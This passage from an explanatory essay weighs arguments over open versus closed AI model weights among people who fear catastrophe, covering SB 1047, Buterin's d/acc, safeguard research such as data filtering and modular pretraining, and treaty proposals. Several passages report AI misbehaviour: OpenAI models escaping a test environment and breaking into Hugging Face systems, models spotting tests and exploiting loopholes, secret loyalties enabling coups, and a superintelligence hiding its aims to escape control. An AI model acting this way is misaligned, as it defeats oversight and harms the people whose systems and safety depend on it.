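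Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who signed both a warning and the Mozilla statement, and such a count would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 experts signed a warning, 100 signed a defence of openness, and ten signed both. If the field has 1,000 experts, we would expect an overlap of ten by chance, so the correlation is zero. If it has 200, we would expect 50, so the two views seem strongly opposed. If it has 10,000, we would expect one, so people who hold one view seem more likely to hold the other. The result depends on how many experts signed neither, and nobody knows whom to include in that group.

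Signatures are also a poor measure of belief. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, contacted 143 early signatories of the pause letter and heard from 37. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter describe, and few had signed because they thought a pause would happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he disagreed with almost every line. Many signed to get the attention of regulators, developers or the public, and some were worried about misinformation, jobs or the concentration of power. The 37 may not be typical, but their answers show that not every signatory feared extinction.

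Mistakes of this kind tend to make a real link look weaker. In the invented survey of 100 people, suppose researchers misclassified ten of the worried people and ten of the unworried, regardless of their views on openness. The apparent correlation would shrink from -0.2 to about -0.12. Some of the weakness that people see in lists of signatories could therefore come from using the lists to classify people.

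### Comments to the US government

In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and technology policy, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open-weight models. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments but did not break them down by position.

The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises 31 responses, 19 from nonprofits and trade bodies and 12 from companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Uber. None of the respondents wanted a general requirement to keep frontier weights closed. But the Open Source Initiative promotes open source and chose which responses to include, so we can't infer from them how common support for such a requirement was among the other 300 or so.

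The summaries are more useful for showing the range of positions among people who broadly accept open models. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". Andreessen Horowitz urged NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies that want to avoid competition. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil society groups, thought that all foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) need risk mitigations, whether open or closed. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, went furthest towards restriction. It wanted the government to designate some risks as unacceptable and set thresholds for action, but warned that overly strict rules could concentrate the market and make AI companies less accountable.

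These are all positions of organisations, which may hold them for commercial reasons or as a compromise between members. It is also rarely clear from the summaries how likely each organisation thinks a catastrophe is. To calculate a correlation from the full set of comments, researchers would have to infer most of the risk beliefs, and would be tempted to infer them from the organisations' stances on openness.

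### California's SB 1047

Risk beliefs and views on openness were more closely linked in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut down models still under their control. The state could have sued developers who didn't comply.

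The bill did not ban open weights, but it could have made a developer responsible for harm from a modified copy of its model, unless someone else had spent heavily on the modifications. Critics argued that this would deter companies from publishing weights.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known computer scientists to warn of catastrophe, supported the bill. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, equally prominent AI researchers who doubt such warnings or give them less weight, opposed it and said it would hurt open-source development. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Judging by these names alone, views on risk would seem to correlate almost perfectly with views on the bill.

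However, six famous people are a very small sample, and journalists and campaigners look for prominent people who disagree clearly. Lists of famous exceptions distort the picture in the opposite direction. A grid with one well-known person for each of the four combinations of views will show zero correlation among those four people, whatever everyone else thinks.

Companies and their staff were more mixed. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model that March, supported SB 1047. OpenAI's leading models were closed and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement, but the company opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. After winning amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, urged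 the governor to sign the bill, which all three of those companies opposed.

The bill also combined several policies, so people could support it without opposing open models. Besides safety plans and legal liability, it included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster to give researchers and startups more access to AI hardware, which many supporters of open models want. Someone could oppose the bill because they preferred federal regulation, or support it because they wanted companies to be liable for harm, without having a firm view on open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing mainly that it singled out models for their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them.

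## Why do some people who fear catastrophe want open models?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks AI might wipe out humanity, but he doesn't want one trusted organisation to control it. In *d/acc* (2025), he rejected the claim that the bill SB 1047 threatened open source, because even Meta's Llama 3 probably cost too little to train to be covered. But he thought the bill was too closely tailored to the AI of its day. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had since trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

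Other people who take catastrophe seriously support open models for more practical reasons. Safety researchers need the weights to study how models work, and organisations under attack want AI that a supplier can't withhold.

### Control of AI as a danger in itself

In 2023 Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at about 10%. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he lowered this to 8% or 9%, partly because AI had improved more slowly over the previous year than many people expected, though progress has since sped up again.

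Buterin set out his position in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he made an exception for AI, which he thought might turn out to be more like a new species that displaces a less intelligent one than like the printing press.

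Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, more than technologies that help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He distrusts central control because he thinks central authorities often create the danger. He cites Covid, where government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. With AI, he thinks a military is the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

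In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, and Buterin both put the risk at around 10%, but Wiblin was more willing to accept centralised control as the lesser evil. He suspected that much of the disagreement about AI came down to trust in authority, and he traced his own trust to growing up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government. Buterin, who comes from Russia, suggested imagining that the government in control would be picked at random from the world's major powers. Their exchange is only an anecdote, but it suggests that differences in trust are one reason why beliefs about risk may predict views on openness so poorly.

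Others share Buterin's worry. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), from Windows on Theory, reviews several ways AI could lead to disaster, including catastrophic misuse, but expresses concern about safety measures that reduce competition or reserve advanced AI for a chosen few. It allows for restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, takes the threat of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously and understands why it makes people want to centralise access. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier.

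*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how a few people could use AI to seize power. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some might refuse. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI that others deploy widely, including in the armed forces. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

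Publishing weights would help with only some of this. It would end a group's exclusive access to a model, but the developer could already have used the model privately for months. Outsiders could search the weights for a secret loyalty, but they might miss it, or the armed forces might be running a different version. Publication would not stop a leader from replacing soldiers with obedient machines, and could even make that easier. Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help with coups, but anyone who has the weights can try to remove that refusal. They also recommend sharing powerful AI among several independent parties. A developer could do this through its own service without publishing anything, for example by giving a legislature the same access as the executive.

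Buterin himself doubts that a balance between many AI systems would last. Suppose one developer's AI starts out 25% more capable than a rival's. If both improve at the same constant percentage rate, the lead stays at 25%. But if AI helps to improve itself, its percentage growth rate might rise with its capability. If that rate is proportional to capability x, then dx/dt = kx², and a system that starts at x₀ reaches x₀ / (1 - kx₀t) at time t. With k = 1 and starting values of 1.25 and 1, the two systems reach 10 and 3.3 by t = 0.7, so the leader is three times as capable as its rival.

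These numbers are invented, and the formula soon gives infinite capability, which is impossible. But the example illustrates why a lag of a few months could become more serious as progress speeds up. Open weights would keep rivals level with the leading developers only if those developers published their best models promptly, which they don't do at present.

Buterin's 2025 proposals also had little to do with publishing weights. He favoured making AI users and companies that offer AI as a service legally liable for harm, and he expected the most powerful models to be closed anyway. If liability proved too weak, he would support creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could quietly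 exempt a favoured company or army.

He does support open source more broadly. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his 2023 endorsement of "a security-focused open-source movement". But he mainly argues against a single centre of control, and competition between several closed developers would partly address that concern.

### What researchers can do with the weights

Someone who studies a closed model through a service usually sees only what goes in and what comes out. Researchers who have the weights can also record the intermediate numbers the model calculates, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. This can help them test whether a model contains information that its answers leave out, or find which part of its internal processing makes it refuse a request. They can also test how easily retraining removes the model's safeguards, and other teams can repeat the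 experiment on the same weights years later.

When EleutherAI started building open models, outsiders could not look inside GPT-3. EleutherAI's Pythia models, published in 2023, come in a range of sizes, each with 154 saved versions from different points in training. Researchers can compare these versions to see when a model picks up an ability or memorises a passage, then look for the cause in the training data, which is also public.

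Testing through a service is harder to rely on. In *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2026), Tan, Vincent and colleagues point out that a developer may monitor outside auditors and can revoke their access. Auditors often can't confirm which version of a model they are testing, whether the public uses the same one, or whether it behaves the same way outside the test.

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The participants concluded that openness can improve safety by letting independent people examine models and build their own protections. They also identified gaps, such as too few safety tests in languages other than English and weak defences against attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Mozilla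 already campaigned for openness, so the event is better evidence of what supporters want to build than of whether open release makes AI safer overall.

A closed developer could offer much of this access without publishing its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, hosts open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers examine and alter their internals remotely. A company could run something similar for its closed models, although researchers would still need its permission. Tan and colleagues also describe a proposed scale of AI audits with four levels, from limited outside testing to checks strong enough to support an international treaty. Most private audits today are at the lowest level, so this alternative mostly doesn't exist yet.

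Weights also don't show how a developer chose the training data or carried out the first stage of training. Both involve important safety decisions, and most developers publish little about either. Tan and colleagues, who support open source, concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded organisations can't keep paying for testing and monitoring.

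Researchers' need for access is a strong reason to publish some capable models, but not necessarily the most capable ones. Researchers can study a dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving testers, in last year's models if it also appears there. If it appears only in frontier models, they need those models or very deep access to them. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, wanted open models for research in 2020, but that didn't commit him to welcoming every later model, and he now campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

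### Defenders who control their own models

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. When investigators tried to use closed models to work out what had happened, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. Investigators have to examine attack code and retrace the intruder's steps, so their requests can look very much like requests for help with an attack.

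Organisations can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. They don't need to persuade a supplier that they are the victim, or send another company logs that may reveal passwords and weak points. They also can't lose access overnight, as users of Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, thinks AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open-weight models the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab, either during the testing of a new model or because an employee or one of the few outsiders with access makes a mistake. He considered the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in trivial, but expected a serious incident to start in the same way. The signatories of the July letter made a related point, in a passage that Willison quotes, when they argued that closed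 models can be breached or fail without outsiders noticing.

The break-in is good evidence that keeping the weights private doesn't contain a model that can act over the internet, but it isn't evidence that publishing them would have been safer. If the weights had been public, anyone could have run the same model and nobody could have shut it down.

Closed developers address the problem of refusals by giving vetted organisations a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This suits a large company that applies in advance, but a small charity or town council may not realise it needs such a model until after it has been attacked. The developer could, however, speed up approval for emergencies.

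A harder problem for supporters of open models is that attackers can download them too. Buterin's test is whether a technology helps defence more than attack. Software companies can use a capable model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, provided customers install the fixes. Defence is harder in biology. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a 2042 pandemic that fades within two months, but only because people already have good air filtering and pocket virus detectors, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine. Until such protections exist, an open model that is good at designing viruses would probably help attackers sooner than it helped defenders. The case for giving defenders capable models is therefore much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology.

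### How far open weights spread power

Many people who worry about corporate power doubt that open weights do much to reduce it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging organisation Signal, and the researchers David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West have argued that open models leave the large technology companies in control of the chips, data and money. Their objection applies whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe.

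Running models at home or in the office seems to offer a way out. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines how well this works by studying llama.cpp, a free program that lets people run open-weight models on their own computers. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models without expensive graphics chips. It can store each weight in as little as half a byte, which makes the weights less precise but shrinks a model with 7 billion of them to about 3.5 gigabytes. The researchers sorted 7,681 accepted code changes by the part of the program they affected and by the contributor's employer, and read company statements to understand why firms took part.

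They found a real spread of power to users and smaller chip makers. People can run models without paying a cloud provider, and the program works with 17 types of hardware, including chips from companies such as Intel and Qualcomm that have little or no share of the data-centre market for AI. But large organisations have become steadily more important:

- Individual contributors made about 65% of accepted changes in the early quarters and about 30% by 2026.
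- Nvidia's share of changes to Vulkan, the part meant to work with any maker's graphics chips, rose from almost nothing to about half. At least one of its additions works only on Nvidia hardware.
- Companies that publish models rarely help to make them run. They made only 6.7% of the changes that support particular models and left most of the work to the program's core team and other contributors.
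- In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. The company now hosts open models, supplies the usual tools for converting them to run locally, and employs the people who maintain the program that runs them.

This is a much weaker form of control than the owner of a closed service has. Anyone may legally copy llama.cpp and develop it separately, and Hugging Face can't switch off a model on somebody's laptop. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that counting code changes measures engineering work, not how many people use the changes or how much the changes matter. Their study is good evidence that local use creates new dependencies, but it doesn't show that anyone has abused them.

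It also deals mostly with models small enough for ordinary computers. Most users of the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, still depend on someone else's data centre. Publishing weights also doesn't restore two older checks on power that Buterin describes in a later essay, republished by ChainCatcher. He argues that distance and the difficulty of coordinating large groups of people used to limit how much power anyone could gather, but no longer do.

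Whoever trains a model also chooses many of its values. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, distinguish this power from control over infrastructure and from the power to define what counts as "open". Their example is DeepSeek, whose model avoided discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the weights of DeepSeek's R1 were open, the search company Perplexity could retrain it to answer such questions, and published its version in February 2025. Most people use a model without modifying it, so its original developer keeps a good deal of influence. But having more open models at least gives users more choice, and Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that variety may also keep AI from settling into a single way of thinking.

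### The case for publicly funded models

If private ownership of the expensive parts is the problem, governments could pay for some of them. Tan and colleagues argue that open source needs public money for computing power, data, and running and adapting models after their initial training. They want institutions that answer to the public, such as universities and national laboratories, to host the models. A company that publishes weights can stop doing so, as Meta did.

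Konwinski's proposal is similar. He opposes unconditional openness but wants a shared research base with enough resources to compete with the leading companies. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the blogger pgasawa, argues that just publishing weaker models wouldn't be enough, because it would avoid the safety problem without changing who holds power.

Public projects have had mixed results. The nonprofit LAION used public supercomputers to train CLAP, which matches sounds with written descriptions and was downloaded 14 million times in January 2026. But nonprofits' general language models are downloaded far less than companies' models. Around the same time, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million monthly downloads, EleutherAI's Pythia had 900,000 and Ai2's Olmo 3-7B had 170,000. European governments spread their computing time over many national-language models, so no project had enough to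 train a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million hours of graphics-chip time, but Tan and colleagues admit that its models are unremarkable so far.

They also answer the objection that governments are slow and that special interests can capture public bodies. They point to the success of GPS and the physics laboratory CERN, and suggest that many countries could run an AI developer together. Shared ownership matters especially to people who fear state power, because a frontier laboratory under one government could become the kind of centre of power Buterin worries about.

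A public developer would still have to decide whether to publish its weights. It could offer everyone cheap access through a service and keep the weights of a dangerous model private. That would widen access while letting the developer monitor use, but users would have to trust the institution in charge.

The table separates the powers that supporters of open models often group together.

| Kind of power | Effect of publishing the weights | What stays concentrated |
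|---|---|---|
| Deciding who can use a finished model | Large: the developer can no longer refuse or cut off users | Hardware for running the largest models |
| Setting a model's values and limits | Moderate: others can retrain it | Defaults, which most people keep |
| Examining how a model works | Large: outsiders can study its internals | Training data and methods, unless published too |
| Building the next frontier model | Small: rivals get a cheaper starting point | Chips, data, money and expertise |
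| Using a new model before its release | None | The developer and anyone it chooses |

Someone who mainly fears that companies will cut off customers or impose their own values has good reason to want open weights. Open weights offer much less protection against a developer or government that uses an unreleased model to seize power. Outside audits, rules on internal use, and competition between several frontier developers would probably help more against that danger.

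## Why do others who fear catastrophe want the most capable models kept closed?

People who want the most capable models to stay closed often accept that openness spreads power and helps researchers. Their main objection is that nobody can take back a published model. If a company discovers that its model can help people make biological weapons, it can switch the model off that day if it has only sold access, but it can do little more than warn people if it has published the weights.

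### A mistake that nobody can undo

The argument has five steps:

1. When developers release a model, they don't know everything it can do.
2. Once people have downloaded it, developers can't see how they use it, so the first sign of a dangerous ability may be an attack.
3. Safeguards don't solve this, because people who have the weights can remove them.
4. Nobody can recall every copy.
5. A dangerous ability that someone discovers a year after release is therefore available to everyone for good.

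Recent testing supports the first step of this argument. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers can miss dangerous abilities. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company in that position can sell access while it learns more about the risks, but it would have to judge them correctly before publishing the weights, because it couldn't take them back.

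A model can also become more dangerous after its release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that other people can train it further or connect it to other systems, so developers can't assume that the behaviour they saw in their own tests will last. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model act by itself (reported in Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, 2026). A harness built after a model's release could make the model more capable, and no developer can test for that in advance.

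Closed models have faults too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But xAI and Google can correct their models for every user at once.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing the worst case. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025, trained a version of it to carry out malicious tasks, and published the original after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel noted in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

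OpenAI was judging marginal risk, the extra risk from a release compared with what people could already do without it. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth of its current level, no release looks alarming compared with the one before, but eight releases more than double the chance (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a particular policy on open weights. They think the benefits may outweigh the risks for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. For models that are, they say developers should avoid releasing weights without running the tests used for closed models and further tests that account for how people might modify the model. They also note that it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open model and misuses it.

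Keeping a model closed protects people only if nobody steals it. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and some protections, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years. The theft of a frontier model could do more harm than the publication of a weaker one, so anyone who relies on closed weights also needs much better security.

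Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading, because people could get comparable ones from elsewhere. This is a serious objection to rules in one country but a weaker one to global rules. It also doesn't show that a developer with a clear lead does no harm by publishing its models.

### Why biology worries them most

Amodei's main example of a danger that favours attackers is biology. In his July post for Anthropic, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. AI may speed up designing a vaccine much more than testing it, manufacturing it and getting it to patients.

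Supporters of open models reply that defenders benefit from them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In biology, AI could help researchers develop treatments and detect outbreaks sooner, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences.

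Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such measures work against AI-assisted threats. They cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. That is weak support for Amodei's view, but his argument about timing doesn't depend on it, because even if defenders eventually win, many people could die before then.

Vaccine researchers also need the weights less than hacking victims do, because they usually work for organisations that could apply in advance for vetted access to a closed model. So even if AI helps biological defence a great deal, that isn't a strong reason to publish a model that is good at designing viruses.

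Seger and colleagues explain why experience with open-source software may be a poor guide to open AI models. A fault in ordinary software is often simple to fix once a programmer finds it. Faults in a large AI model take more time and money to find, researchers may not know how to fix them, and people who want to exploit them have good reason to keep the old version.

The safety tests that Amodei wants can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack, but not how quickly factories and hospitals would respond. People could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the model should be kept closed.

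### Can safeguards survive release?

The case for closed models would be weaker if developers could build safeguards that last after a model is published. One approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms linked to biological threats. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

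The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They had to repair the test first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered ones, and did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options. Filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

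Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of related text. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

These are the best results so far for an open model, but they have important limits:

- As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, 10,000 steps is not many, and anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the harder part may be finding good training material. The fairly harmless set they used cost its creators more than $200,000.
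- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood every attack.
- The models were small and had no training as chatbots. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from related science.
- Filtering seems to work for specialised facts but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. It therefore offers little to people whose main fear is a model that pursues its own aims.

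Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the virology and another without it, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Amodei cited this research in July.

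The GRAM method adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on ordinary text, its main part learns as usual. When it trains on virology, the virology module always learns, but the main part learns only some of the time (about half the time in the most realistic experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module. The developer can keep the module for trusted users and delete it for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights.

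The researchers scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The first three rows of this table come from a small model trained on children's stories, with story topics standing in for dangerous subjects. The last row comes from a model with 800 million weights.

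| What the researchers measured | Separately filtered models | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics they kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One topic they removed | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Removed subjects in realistic text, with half the training data unlabelled | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Lower scores are better in the last two rows. Even a model that has never seen a topic scores well above zero, because much of the task is predicting ordinary English. The last row matters because developers can't label trillions of words perfectly. When filtering misses a document, the whole model learns from it, but with GRAM, much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology still seems to collect in the virology module.

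The 800-million-weight model had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching each module on or off gives 16 versions from a single training run. In further tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the separation became clearer as the models grew.

Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted knowledge, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. But they used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They measured only how well the model predicts text, and didn't test whether it can help with a real task or what happens when developers later train it to follow instructions. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

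The hardest problem for both methods is dangerous knowledge that developers can't separate from useful knowledge. Cybersecurity may be the clearest case, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Developers may not be able to build an open model that is excellent at programming but useless for hacking.

### Keeping the benefits without publishing the weights

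People who oppose publishing the most capable models disagree about what should happen instead. Elizabeth Seger led a study of other ways to achieve the goals of openness. She shares the worry about concentrated power, so she has a strong reason to want good alternatives.

Seger and colleagues considered alternatives to open release that could serve three of its aims: letting outsiders examine models, speeding up useful progress, and spreading control over AI. To let outsiders examine models, developers could give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get. They could also release a model to larger and larger groups and stop if problems appear. To spread control, they could give the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI. Seger and colleagues concede that all these alternatives have shortcomings. They also expect that some models will become safe to publish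 later, as society becomes better prepared, so in some cases they are arguing for delay rather than permanent secrecy.

Özcan and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, with stricter conditions for releasing more advanced models. In some high-stakes fields, only verified users could obtain the weights, and only for approved purposes. This would let a hospital run a model on its own computers, but a single leak would have the same effect as publication.

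Anthropic's preferred rule would require testing for every sufficiently capable model, without a presumption that the weights should stay closed. Critics see such proposals as a way for closed labs to protect themselves from competition. But Seger and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities and nonprofits, had already called for risk assessments and government oversight in 2023, so the idea doesn't depend on a company's interests.

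### Why some would stop closed labs too

Pause advocates think that keeping the weights private does little about the main danger, because a company can build a dangerous system without releasing its weights. The *Summary* (2026) of a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) begins with the claim that if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. MIRI expects such a system to escape human control.

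*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations and required approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Both limits would apply whether or not the developer released the weights. The treaty would rule out training DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10²⁴. The closed frontier models of the time generally used even more.

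People could keep using existing models. But inspectors would monitor every collection of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained at today's 10²⁴ limit with 10²² calculations, which would need no approval. Scher and colleagues recognise that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they don't see how else a limit on computing power could last.

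Open weights are a secondary issue under this plan, but they still matter. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. Controlling its use would be close to impossible if the developer had published the model's weights.

Even people close to MIRI disagree about how to get there. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path that starts with transparency and confidence-building between countries. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps that would let AI research continue. It says the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

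### Why Scott Alexander is neutral

Scott Alexander fears an AI takeover but doesn't want to campaign against open weights. He explained why in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

He used to be more worried about openness. When OpenAI planned in 2016 to share its work, he and several others objected because they expected advanced AI to consist of clever algorithms that anyone could copy and improve. They didn't yet know how much would depend on computing power and large-scale training. If they had been right, everyone with an open model could have run their own frontier lab. Instead, people can use an open model but mostly lack the computing power to build a better one.

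Alexander also thinks open weights add little to the risk of takeover for now. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, so the closed labs don't have a safe system that careless hobbyists could make unsafe. If the labs did solve the problem, he expects their lead of about six months would give their AI systems time to warn people and prepare defences.

He is more worried about misuse, but expects governments to react after the first serious incident. He thinks campaigners should spend their limited political influence on dangers that give no useful warning, such as takeover, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminal hacking would give a useful warning, because billions of dollars in damage would probably lead to a ban long before society collapsed.

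He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. He expects that even an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would cause a panic and a ban.

The main weakness in this argument, as Alexander acknowledges, is that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. For AI to go from making attackers twice as effective to making them 1,000 times as effective, their effectiveness must double about nine times. Suppose it doubles every six months, and an AI-assisted attack serious enough to alarm the government happens once a year on average. The nine doublings would take four and a half years, and the chance of no such warning in that time would be about 1%. If effectiveness doubles every two months, they would take 18 months, and the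 chance of no warning would rise to 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much his position depends on the speed of progress. He thinks AI would also make attacks more frequent, which would reduce the chance of no warning, and that hacking would alarm people first.

Alexander values open weights because they let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. He doubts that open models will remain acceptable in the long run, but thinks their supporters should have a chance to prove him wrong. He says he knows of no AI safety organisation that has focused mainly on opposing open weights. A few have proposed policies that would rule out some open models, but they treat this as a side effect.

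One difficulty with his plan to wait is that nobody can recall a published model. A ban after the first serious attack would stop companies from publishing stronger models, but anyone could keep the one the attackers used. That model may be capable of only limited harm if open models improve gradually, but if a single release is much more capable than earlier ones, the first attack could itself be catastrophic.

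## Why do people who want faster AI, or doubt catastrophe, also disagree about openness?

In March 2024 the investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla argued on X about whether developers should publish advanced AI. Both dismiss the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, and neither wants to slow it down. Andreessen supported open models, while Khosla thought that publishing the best ones would hand them to China. Others who doubt catastrophe or want faster AI also disagree about openness, and those who agree often have different reasons.

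### Growth and distrust of gatekeepers

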